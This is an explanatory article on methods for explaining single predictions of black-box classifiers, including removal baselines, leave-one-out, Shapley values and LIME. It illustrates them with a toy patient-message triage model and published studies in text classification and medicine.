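# Explaining single predictions of black-box classifiers by their input features, in text classification and medicine

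## What it means to explain one prediction

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are programs that estimate from a hospital record whether a patient is at high risk of dying. Developers usually train a classifier on examples whose class they already know, using an algorithm that adjusts the program until its outputs match the known classes as closely as possible. The trained program takes in a list of *features*, which are individual inputs such as a word in a document or a laboratory value, and computes a *score* for a class, which people often read as a probability. The surrounding system compares the score with a *threshold*, and the result determines the *decision*, such as sending a message to the spam folder or sounding an alarm on the ward.

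Many classifiers are *black boxes*. Users can observe their outputs, but their workings are hidden or too complex to follow. An *instance-level explanation* accounts for the output on one input by identifying the features that led to it, such as particular words in a message or measurements in a patient's record. Researchers have devised several methods for producing these explanations, and two methods can give different answers for the same input.

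### A triage classifier with three words

A very small classifier makes the terms concrete. Suppose a clinic uses software to sort incoming messages from patients, and the software checks each message for the words "chest", "pain" and "sweating". Each word is a feature, with the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The score for the class "urgent" is

score = 0.1 + 0.1·chest + 0.2·pain + 0.4·chest·pain + 0.1·sweating

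and the clinic treats a message as urgent if it scores 0.5 or more. Three yes-or-no features allow eight different inputs.

| chest | pain | sweating | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | not urgent |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | not urgent |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | not urgent |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | not urgent |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | not urgent |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | not urgent |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | urgent |
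| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | urgent |

The message "I have chest pain and I keep sweating" contains all three words, so its score is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9. Each word adds a fixed amount on its own, and the *interaction* 0.4·chest·pain adds another 0.4 only when both "chest" and "pain" are present. So "chest" raises the score by 0.1 in a message without "pain" and by 0.5 in a message with it. Some explanation methods give each word an *attribution*, a number for its share of the score. These methods must assign the 0.4 to "chest", to "pain", or partly to each, and the formula doesn't determine which.

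The task is realistic. In *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, Pham, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2024) had two kidney specialists sort 150 simulated messages into non-urgent, urgent and emergent, then gave the same messages to ChatGPT-4. Such a model processes the whole text of a message, and nobody could list all its possible outputs in a table.

### Why builders cannot read their own models

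*How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* distinguishes three forms of opacity, caused by deliberate secrecy by companies or states, by a lack of technical training, and by machine learning algorithms themselves and the scale at which they operate. Disclosure would remove the first and education would remove the second, but neither would help the people who built the model, because they already have the code and know how to read it.

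The problem of scale is clearest in text. To turn documents into features, developers make a table with one row per document and one column per word in the vocabulary. Each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the document, often weighted so that rare words count for more. Martens and Provost write in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* that such vocabularies range from tens of thousands to millions of words and phrases. Even a linear model, the simplest kind, whose score is a weighted sum with no interactions, has one weight for every word. The usual remedy is to list the words with the largest weights, but a single document contains only a tiny part of the vocabulary, so few of the listed words may appear in it. For more complicated models, such as large collections of decision trees that vote on the answer, Martens and Provost consider it "essentially impossible"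 to understand exactly how they classify documents.

A patient's record usually has far fewer features than a vocabulary has words, but its measurements can interact. The triage formula has three features and one interaction. With twenty yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 possible inputs and 190 pairs that might interact, as well as larger groups, and laboratory values are rarely yes-or-no. The builders of such a model can compute its score for any patient, but they lack a description of the whole model that is short enough to keep in mind.

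### One case and the whole model

A *global* explanation describes a model's behaviour over all its possible inputs. This is easy for a small linear model, because one set of weights describes how each feature relates to the prediction in every case. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) argues that complex models can't be summarised this compactly, but that their behaviour on one sample is easier to describe. Even in the triage classifier, how much "chest" matters depends on the other words in the message, so it has a definite answer only for a given message, such as one that also contains "pain".

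A global summary can also be correct and still miss the reason for a particular case. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) demonstrated this on a classic set of measurements from 150 iris flowers. They trained a classifier to separate one species, *Iris versicolor*, from two others. Petal size was the most important feature, but the classifier distinguished *Iris setosa* by its smaller petals and *Iris virginica* by its larger ones, compared with *versicolor*. Knowing that petal size matters to the model as a whole therefore doesn't explain which way it counted for a single flower, or why.

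An instance-level explanation of one case does not necessarily apply to the next. Martens and Provost therefore exclude applications such as credit scoring, where regulators may require a lender to justify every decision a model could make before using it. Lenders have tended to meet that requirement with linear models with a few intuitive variables, even where more complex models predict better.

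The kind of explanation a person needs also depends on what they hope to learn. Martens and Provost distinguish explanations of how the world works from explanations of how the model works, and they divide the latter into how it works in general and how it works on a particular case. Their main application was a system that keeps advertisements off objectionable web pages. An advertiser may want to know why the system blocked one page, a manager has to approve the model before it is deployed, and a developer wants to find its errors.

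In one of their cases, explaining the classification of a single web page revealed something about the world. The word "welcome" helped to mark the page as adult content, which looked odd until they considered that the front pages of such sites often welcome visitors and ask them to confirm that they are adults. The inference worked because the model had picked up a real regularity. If "welcome" had been an accident of the training data, the explanation would have been just as accurate about the model, but the right response would have been to repair the model. An analyst could not have distinguished the two situations from the explanation alone.

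### Score, decision and quality

Someone looking at the message that scored 0.9 can ask three questions. The first is what raised the score to 0.9. The second is what put the message on the urgent side of the threshold. The third is how good the model is, which means how often the messages it marks as urgent come from patients who need urgent care, and how often it misses such patients. Each question needs different evidence, and a good answer to one can be useless for another.

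The word "sweating" adds 0.1 to the score of every message that contains it, so any explanation of the 0.9 should include it. But adding or removing it never moves a message in the table across the 0.5 threshold. The decision depends only on whether "chest" and "pain" are both present. If the clinic is short of staff and raises the threshold to 0.85, the score and each word's share in it stay the same, but "sweating" becomes decisive, because without it the message would score 0.8 and join the ordinary queue. An explanation of the decision therefore has to take the threshold into account, unlike an explanation of the score. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) criticizes the common practice of explaining decisions with attributions on the same grounds, because a feature can have a large weight in the prediction without affecting the decision.

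Neither kind of explanation shows whether the model is any good. The message "The chest pain and sweating have gone, thank you" also scores 0.9, for the same reasons as the message from the patient whose symptoms continue. "My chest feels tight and I'm sweating" scores 0.3 because the word "pain" is missing. An explanation can account fully for both scores, but the clinic would still give the recovered patient priority over the one with symptoms. Finding out how often this happens takes *evaluation*, which means running the classifier on many cases with known outcomes, ideally cases not used in its training, and counting the errors. *Use of Natural Language Processing of Patient-Initiated Electronic Health Record Messages*, a cohort study of 10,172 patients, reports 94% accuracy and 85% sensitivity (the share of true cases that a model catches) for a model that picks out messages reporting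 COVID-19. Those figures don't show why the model classified any one message as it did.

*Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) draws a similar line between explanation and evaluation for medical systems. It places the question of which characteristics drove one patient's mortality score under one design principle, and robustness and calibration (the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies) under another. It also cites interviews in which clinicians regarded a certainty score as a sort of explanation. A certainty score does not identify any features, but the clinicians' view is understandable, since a doctor deciding whether to act on a prediction wants to know both where it came from and how far to trust it.

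### From MYCIN to methods for any classifier

People wanted programs to explain their advice before most of the models that now need explaining existed. MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, used several hundred if-then rules acquired from experts. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, traces MYCIN's explanations to a debugging command called RULE, which displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realized that physicians could use the same display if it were in English, so they wrote a translator. By 1975 Randall Davis had replaced RULE with the commands WHY and HOW. The group later surveyed 200 physicians and found that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program.

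*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a session with MYCIN. The program asks whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program replies with Rule 037. Earlier steps have established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. When the physician types WHY again, the program moves one step up the chain of reasoning and explains that it needs the family to identify the organism. Typing HOW shows the rules or answers behind an established fact. For the gram stain, the program replies that the physician had supplied the result.

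Explanations like these were *faithful*, or true to what the program did, because the program displayed the rules it was using. According to the retrospective, though, MYCIN contained no information about why a rule's conclusion followed from its conditions, so a physician could learn how the program handled a case but little about the medicine behind the rules.

A classifier trained on data usually has no expert's rules to show. Martens and Provost observe that the equivalent of a rule trace is often a mathematical function applied to the case, which gives a score but no justification. Baehrens and colleagues, however, named decision trees as the only existing method that explained individual predictions. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) counted more, including naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier whose predictions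 split easily into one contribution per feature. It illustrates this with an adult woman travelling third class on the *Titanic*. The model gave her a 67% chance of survival, compared with an overall survival rate of 32%. Her sex accounted for all of the increase, while her class lowered her chance and her age lowered it slightly.

That calculation works only for naive Bayes, so a hospital that switched to a better model of another type would also need a new kind of explanation. Between 2008 and 2010, several researchers published methods that apply to any classifier. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008) took one feature at a time and measured how far the prediction moved, on average, when that feature's value varied. Štrumbelj and Kononenko objected that this fails when features duplicate each other. In the logical expression "1 OR 1", hiding either value leaves the answer at 1, so the method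 credits neither, although the two values are the only reasons for that answer. Their method examines every subset of the features and divides the credit using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so they estimate the result from a sample.

Baehrens and colleagues instead explain a prediction by the gradient of the class probability at that input, which gives, for each feature, the rate at which the probability would rise or fall if that feature increased slightly. If a classifier outputs only a class, they fit a second classifier to imitate it and use the gradient of the second one. They report that, in a test on predicting whether chemical compounds cause mutations, the explanations agreed with what chemists know about toxic groups of atoms. A slight increase has a clearer meaning for a blood value than for the word "chest",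 which is either in a message or not.

All of these methods return a number for each feature. Martens and Provost doubted that this would work for text. According to them, the sampling method could handle up to about 200 variables and took hours to run. The explanation of one web page might contain thousands of non-zero numbers, and even a reader who looked only at the largest numbers would not know which combination of words had led to the classification.

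## How a feature is removed from an input

A simple way to measure a feature's contribution to a score is to compute the score with and without the feature and take the difference. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26 explanation methods that do some version of this, some for single predictions and some for whole models. It compares the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for the cause of an event by comparing two situations that differ in only one respect.

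Most trained classifiers need a value for every feature. A model that expects twenty laboratory values can't compute a score from nineteen, so the person explaining the prediction has to replace the twentieth with a substitute, called the *baseline*. The baseline can be a single fixed value or a series of values drawn from a source, in which case the method averages the resulting scores. Either way, the attribution depends on the baseline as well as on the model.

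### Replacing a word

In the triage classifier, removing "pain" just changes a 1 to a 0. Setting the value to 0 also works for any classifier that reads a table of word counts, where most values are zero anyway.

Language models process words in order, and deleting one can leave an unnatural sentence. Without "pain", "I have chest pain and I keep sweating" becomes "I have chest and I keep sweating", which few patients would write. One alternative is to replace the word with a *mask token*, a placeholder that developers used to hide words when they first trained some language models to predict them. People with access to the model's internals can also set the numbers that represent the word to zero, or stop the rest of the model from using that word. Anyone who can only send text to the system has to edit the text.

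A second language model can also fill the gap with likely words. The explanation method then averages the classifier's scores over these substitutes, giving more weight to the likelier ones. The sentence stays readable, but the substitutes depend on the surrounding words. After "chest", the language model may well fill in "pain", which restores the removed word and leaves the score almost unchanged. Unlike deletion, which measures the effect of removing the word, this method measures what "pain" added beyond what the rest of the message already implied.

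### Replacing a measurement

Laboratory values and vital signs rarely have a value that means "absent". Suppose a hospital model adds 0.004 to a patient's risk score for every heartbeat per minute, and a patient has a heart rate of 80. With a baseline of zero, the attribution is 80 × 0.004 = 0.32, but this compares the patient with someone whose heart has stopped. If patients on the ward average 90, the attribution against that average is −0.04. Against a healthy reference value of 70, it is +0.04. The same reading lowers the score in one explanation and raises it in the other, and both are correct about the model. They compare the patient with different people. (Developers often rescale measurements so that 0 stands for the average, and then the first two baselines coincide.)

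Another option is to draw replacement values from other patients' records. For a model that adds up its inputs, the average result over many draws is the same as the result of substituting the average value. The two methods differ when the model contains a cutoff. For example, a model might add 0.2 to its output if the heart rate is above 100. For a patient at 110, substituting the ward average of 90 removes the whole 0.2. If 30% of the other patients are above 100, random draws keep the 0.2 30% of the time, so the average drop is 0.14.

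The baseline can also depend on the case. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* gives the example of a card transaction flagged after being made abroad, and suggests replacing the location with the cardholder's home country. A hospital could similarly use a patient's own previous reading as the baseline, and the explanation would show how much the change since that reading moved the score.

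### Removing one feature at a time

The simplest removal method takes out each feature separately and puts it back before trying the next. Researchers call this *leave-one-out* for text and *occlusion* for images. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write the importance of a word as

importance of word *i* = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word *i*)

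where *x* is the text, *y* is the class the model originally predicted, and f is the probability it gives to that class. A text of *n* words therefore takes *n* extra runs of the model. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, described leave-one-out as one of the two predominant kinds of explanation in language processing.

For the triage message that contains all three words and scores 0.9, the calculation gives these results:

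| Word removed | Score without it | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| chest | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| pain | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| sweating | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The drops add up to 1.2, but the message scores only 0.8 more than an empty one, which scores 0.1. Removing "chest" lowers the score by the 0.1 that the word adds on its own and the 0.4 from its interaction with "pain". Removing "pain" lowers it by that word's own 0.2 and the same 0.4. Removing one word at a time therefore counts the interaction twice, and it would count an interaction among three words three times.

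Adding each word on its own to the empty message has the opposite fault. The words raise the score by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, a total of 0.4 that leaves out the interaction. Removing one feature at a time can also undercount, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's "1 OR 1" example, where the drops add up to 0.

Each drop correctly measures how much the score would change if only that word were missing, but the drops can't serve as shares of the score. Removing the words one after another without putting them back gives drops that add up to the correct total, but each word's drop then depends on the order. If "chest" goes first, it accounts for 0.5 and "pain" for 0.2, but if "pain" goes first, it accounts for 0.6 and "chest" for 0.1. Shapley values average each word's drop over all possible orders. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that leave-one-out values cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case.

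### When two features carry the same information

A hospital database may store one measurement twice, such as a temperature in both Celsius (X1) and Fahrenheit (X2). Suppose that both columns are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and that a patient has the value 1 in each. The model's score is X1, and the model does not use X2.

*Independent* replacement removes X1 by drawing its value from other patients without regard to X2, which breaks the correlation between the features. The draws average 0, so the score falls from 1 to 0 and X1 gets an attribution of 1. *Conditional* replacement keeps the correlation by drawing only from patients whose X2 is also 1. Because X2 is an exact copy of X1, all of these patients have 1 for X1 as well, so the score doesn't change and X1 gets an attribution of 0.

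With conditional replacement, removing X2 alone also leaves the score unchanged, so single removal gives neither column any credit. A method that averages over the orders in which columns are restored gives each column 0.5, because whichever one is restored first brings back the whole score. X2 therefore gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use almost the same example to argue for independent replacement. They distinguish the patient's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. The characteristics may depend on each other in ways that nobody fully knows, but the entered numbers directly cause the output, and anyone can change one of them without changing the others. An explanation of the program should report the effect of such a change, and changing X2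 has no effect.

They also ran 1,000 trials on motion data from smartphones. In each trial they picked four features at random, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and compared the explanations with an answer they could calculate exactly: the feature's weight times the distance of its value from the mean. Independent replacement came closer to this answer. But the answer by definition gives no credit to anything the formula leaves out, so the trials measure how far conditional replacement departs from that standard without testing whether the standard is right.

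Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem in a medical model. They trained a linear model on 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. Of the ten available features, the model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional replacement still gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. They point out that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude from such an explanation that the model uses a forbidden feature.

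Conditional replacement is also hard to carry out. With many precise measurements, each of a patient's values may occur nowhere else in the data, so fixing any one feature leaves only the patient's own record as a match. The first feature restored then receives the entire attribution, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same attribution, regardless of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi tried accepting records with similar values instead, but the attributions changed with how similar the records had to be, and they saw no clear way to choose that threshold.

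The argument for conditional replacement is that independent replacement can create unrealistic inputs. Drawing a patient's sex independently of the rest of the record can produce a pregnant man, and nothing in the model's training determined how it should score such a record. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how often such combinations spoil an explanation. They generated 10,000 artificial records with 20 features each. In a normal record, all the features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features were close to the opposite value from the rest. A model learned to identify the outliers with 100% accuracy, and a correct explanation had to give those five features the five largest attributions. With independent replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the data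 had little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. These errors occurred because mixing values from different records created new outliers, which the model scored as outliers. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors.

In a second experiment, on concealing a model's dependence on a feature, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The altered network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. Independent replacement gave sex an average attribution of zero over the data set in the altered network, while conditional replacement gave similar explanations for both networks. The altered network could stop using the "sex" column and still make nearly the same predictions from features that correlate with it.

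The diabetes and census results show the same behaviour, which is a fault in one and a virtue in the other. Conditional replacement credits a feature for the information it carries, even if the model gets that information from other features, while independent replacement credits only the features the model uses. A hospital that wants to know whether a mistyped temperature set off an alarm needs independent replacement. A hospital that suspects its model treats men and women differently would learn more from conditional replacement, but a large attribution for sex would not confirm the suspicion, because the model might be either reconstructing the patient's sex or using a legitimate measurement that happens to differ between men and women.

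### Methods that differ only in the replacement

Covert and colleagues describe every removal method by how it removes features, which output it examines, and how it summarizes the effects. The output may be the score for one input or the model's error over a whole data set. The summary may be the drop from removing each feature alone, a Shapley value, or a selected group of features. The well-known methods in this table all explain the score for one input with Shapley values, so they differ only in how they remove features.

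| Method | What stands in for the absent features |
|---|---|
| IME, 2009 version | Nothing: a separate model, trained without them, computes the score |
| IME, 2010 version | Values drawn evenly from each feature's whole range |
| QII | Values from the data, drawn separately for each feature |
| KernelSHAP | Values drawn together from the data, without regard to the features that remain |
| SHAP, as first defined | Values that occur together with the features that remain |
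| TreeSHAP | For decision trees, an average over the branches, weighted by how many cases follow each one |

The 2010 version of IME is Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method. The 2009 version needs no baseline, but it requires training a new model for every subset of features, or more than a million models for 20 features. It also explains this whole family of models, although the user may have asked about only one of them.

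SHAP's original definition uses conditional replacement, but KernelSHAP, a practical implementation, uses independent replacement because it is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider independent replacement the correct method and the original definition a mistake. Covert and colleagues, two of whom devised SHAP, defend the definition, arguing that only conditional replacement is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

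Some methods don't fully remove the feature. Blurring part of an image leaves large shapes visible. In tables, LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, replaces a category with a different one, so a yes-or-no feature always flips. Covert and colleagues object that the replacement in such methods still depends on the original value. A patient recorded as having diabetes is compared with one known not to have it, rather than with one whose status is unknown.

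### Inputs unlike the training data

The clearest examples of how a model can behave on inputs it never met in training come from text. Feng and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important word from a question for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One model read a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When only the word "did" was left of the question, the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence had risen from 0.78 to 0.91. The questions in this reading test shrank to an average of 2.27 words. On samples that the model had answered correctly, crowd workers' score fell from about 81 to 32 out of 100 when they saw only the shortened questions.

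These remnants do not look like reasons, but the removal method is not always the cause. In another example, the passage named the places where two football teams had practised, and the question asked about the Broncos. The first word removed was "Broncos". Without it, a reader could not tell which team the question meant, but the model's confidence hardly changed. Leave-one-out would therefore give "Broncos" a low importance. That explanation would be faithful, because the model made little use of the word, and it would reveal a fault in the model.

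The importance of a word also proved unstable. In a question about a company that had won a free advertisement, removing one word that had seemed unimportant changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A list of word importances may therefore hold only for the exact wording used to compute it.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that, for a given trained model, the replacement of a feature causes the drop in score, even if the resulting input is strange. They therefore reject the objection that the drop is ambiguous because either the missing information or the strangeness could have caused it. They object instead that such explanations partly reflect chance. Suppose somebody trains a language model to classify single words as positive or negative,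 and explains each result by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation then compares a word's score with the score of the mask token, which never appeared in the training for this task. The mask token's score can depend largely on the random numbers from which training started, so training the model again on the same data could change every attribution.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words by applying each to the same randomly chosen words and measuring how accurate the classifiers remained. They used BERT and RoBERTa, two language models far smaller than current ones, so the size of the differences may not carry over. Accuracy fell least when they replaced words with mask tokens or blocked the model's access to them. Setting the numbers that represent a word to zero gave accuracy up to 10.45 percentage points lower than using a mask token. Replacing words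 with likely substitutes from a language model should produce the most natural text, but accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best method. Hase and colleagues treat lost accuracy as a sign of unfamiliar input, but a fluent substitute can also lower accuracy by changing the meaning, as when "terrible" replaces "great" in a film review.

To address this, they trained the classifier on texts with gaps as well as intact ones, adding a copy of each training text with at least half of its words removed and the correct class unchanged. Accuracy on intact texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six data sets, while accuracy on texts with gaps rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement made almost no difference anymore. However, only the developer can retrain the classifier this way, so a hospital that buys access to a finished one has to explain it as it is.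 The explanations also describe the retrained model instead of the original.

A user working from outside the classifier can at least choose more natural variations of a text. Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, point out that dropping words at random produces incomplete sentences, and that a short text offers few variations to learn from. For example, a three-word message has only seven besides the original. They therefore trained a neural network to generate realistic texts similar to the one being explained. In tests, they found that the explanations relied strongly on this generator, which is itself a black box. They then built a second version that edits existing texts step by step, choosing words that fit the words next to them.

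## LIME: fitting a simple model around one document

Removing one word at a time doesn't show what happens when several words disappear together. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which deletes many random combinations of words, records the classifier's score for each shortened text, and fits a simple formula to the results. This formula, called a *surrogate model*, imitates the classifier only for texts close to the original. "Model-agnostic" means that the method works with any classifier, because it needs only the scores.

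### From a document to a list of coefficients

LIME first turns the document into a list of the distinct words it contains, each with the value 1 for present or 0 for absent. The explanation uses words because a person has to read it, but the classifier may use something different, such as lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each word.

LIME next makes altered copies of the document. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the standard software does this. For each copy of a document with *d* distinct words, the software picks a number *s* from 1 to *d*, with every number equally likely, and deletes every occurrence of *s* randomly chosen words. By default it makes 5,000 copies, which range evenly from almost intact to empty. The classifier then scores each copy.

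Copies that resemble the original should count for more, so LIME gives each one a weight using a function called a *kernel*:

weight = exp(−D² / 2ν²)

D is the cosine distance between the copy and the original. For a copy missing *s* of the *d* words, it equals 1 − √(1 − *s*/*d*), so the weight depends only on how many words are missing. The *kernel width* ν controls how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. (Ribeiro and colleagues write σ² in place of 2ν², which only rescales the width.) At the default width of 0.25, a copy missing half its words has a weight of 0.50, and a copy missing 90% of them has a weight of 0.02.

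Finally, LIME looks for the surrogate *g* that minimizes

Σ weight(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where the sum runs over all copies *z*, f(z) is the classifier's score, and g(z) is a constant plus one coefficient for each word present. The surrogate may use at most *K* words, which keeps the explanation short. Finding the best *K* words exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues select them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of the selected words by least squares. The user sees these coefficients, usually as a bar chart. A positive coefficient means that the word raises the score, and a negative one means that it lowers it. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took less than three seconds on a laptop.

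### The triage message at three kernel widths

The triage message with "chest", "pain" and "sweating" has eight possible versions, counting the intact message and the empty one. Fitting a surrogate to all eight with equal weights gives

surrogate score = 0.3·chest + 0.4·pain + 0.1·sweating

with a constant of 0. The surrogate has no interactions, so the fit splits the 0.4 equally between "chest" and "pain". The coefficient of "chest" is the average of the 0.1 it adds without "pain" and the 0.5 it adds with "pain".

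This surrogate's score differs from the classifier's by 0.1 on every version of the message. It gives the intact message 0.8 instead of 0.9. It gives a message with only "pain" and "sweating" 0.5 instead of 0.4, which would make that message urgent when the classifier's score does not.

Narrowing the kernel changes the coefficients:

| Kernel width | chest | pain | sweating | Surrogate's score for the intact message |
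|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

At a width of 0.10, only the intact message and the three versions missing one word have any real influence on the fit, so each coefficient equals the drop in the classifier's score when that word alone is removed. The surrogate matches the classifier on those four versions, but it scores the empty message −0.3, while the classifier scores it 0.1.

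A reader could therefore learn that "chest" contributed either 0.3 or 0.5 to the same score from the same classifier. Both numbers are correct, but they summarize the classifier's behaviour over different ranges of messages, and a bar chart of coefficients doesn't show which range the software used. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling users how well the surrogate fits the copies, which would help expose a poor surrogate but can't show which kernel width to use. In this example, the weighted fit becomes nearly perfect as the kernel narrows, even if the user wanted to know about more than single deletions.

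Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, so a reader would have drawn opposite conclusions about the word depending on the width.

### The newsgroup classifier

The best-known use of LIME on text explains a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to distinguish internet discussion posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The classifier was correct on 94% of the posts held out from training. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high importance to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. With the headers removed,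 the classifier relied instead on the names of people who posted often.

The held-out posts came from the same groups and had the same kinds of headers, so the 94% accuracy was little evidence of how well the classifier would do elsewhere. To find out, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject. The classifier was right on 57.3% of them, compared with 50% for guessing. They also trained a version without many of the misleading words. Its accuracy was lower on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

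The explanation gave a plausible reason for the failure that the accuracy figure had concealed, although only the new pages showed how large the failure was. Spotting the problem also took a reader who knew that "Posting" is irrelevant to religion. For a laboratory value with an unfamiliar link to a disease, the same kind of judgement would be much harder. (Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people could detect bad classifiers from explanations, including one that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture.)

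### What LIME recovers from simple models

One way to check LIME is to apply it to models whose workings are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, restricting each model to at most ten words for any one review. They then counted how many of those words appeared in LIME's ten-word explanations. On average, more than 90% did, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. This is good evidence that LIME can find the right words, but the test doesn't measure whether it gives them the right coefficients, so in the triage example LIME would score 100% at every kernel width in the table.

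Mardaoui and Garreau left out the step that selects *K* words and derived a formula for the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of copies grows. The formula implies that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their separate explanations. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations. For a model that only checks whether one word is present, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and every other word 0.

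Mardaoui and Garreau also consider a model that returns 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In a review with all three words, deleting any one of them leaves the output at 1, as in the "1 OR 1" example, so LIME with an extremely narrow kernel would give all three an importance of zero. For a long review and a very wide kernel, their formula gives about 0.7 for "food", 0.2 for each of the other two, and almost nothing for the rest of the review. LIME finds these words because some copies lack several of them at once. A wide kernel therefore has an advantage when words can stand in for each other, but it describes the effects of small changes less exactly. In 100 runs with the default settings on a review with 35 distinct words, LIME's coefficients followed the predicted pattern.

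For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a word comes to about

1.36 × the word's weight in the model × the word's value in the document

where the value is the rarity-weighted word count known as TF-IDF. The factor of 1.36 arises because the software rescales these values for each copy so that their squares add up to 1. Deleting some words therefore raises the values of those that remain. As the factor is roughly the same for every word, LIME ranks the words correctly, but its coefficients overstate each word's term in the model's sum by about a third. The derivation assumes a very wide kernel and a document in which no word dominates, although the result also matched experiments at the default width.

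LIME is less accurate on short texts. Applying the same formula to the triage message at the default settings gives 0.33 for "chest", 0.43 for "pain" and only 0.03 for "sweating", although "sweating" adds 0.1 to the score of any message that contains it. The random sampling always deletes at least one word, so the only copy that contains both "chest" and "pain" lacks "sweating". That copy has the highest score, which leads the fit to give "sweating" too low a weight. The distortion shrinks as texts get longer, because many copies then keep all three words.

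### Why repeated runs differ

LIME chooses its deletions at random, so a second run on the same text and classifier uses different copies and can produce different coefficients. A review with 35 distinct words has more than 34 billion possible versions, and the software tries 5,000. If two words have similar coefficients, their order may change between runs. Fixing the starting point of the random number generator makes the results repeatable but no more accurate. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation, which a single bar chart does not show.

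More copies reduce the variation. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the coefficients settle around fixed values when the number of copies is large enough, but the number their proof requires is too large to be of much practical use. It grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, and at the default kernel width it includes a factor of more than 10⁶⁹. This is a worst-case bound, so it doesn't show that 5,000 copies are too few. A user can better judge whether they are enough by running LIME several times and checking how much the coefficients vary.

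A slight change to the text can also change the explanation, and then the classifier may be responsible. Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to separate the classifier's effect from the explanation method's. They used LIME and two methods based on Shapley values to explain the predictions of three types of neural network on four collections of texts. In one condition they added random noise to the numbers that represent the words, which affected how the classifier processed the text. In the other they added noise only to the classifier's output probabilities.

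Noise in the input changed the ranking of the words, and more noise changed it further. Noise in the output changed neither the ranking nor the five most important words. Tang and colleagues concluded that the classifier is more likely than the explanation method to be the main source of unstable explanations. To support this, they simulated the equations that LIME solves for sentences of 20 to 40 words and found that small errors in the scores did not lead to disproportionate errors in the coefficients.

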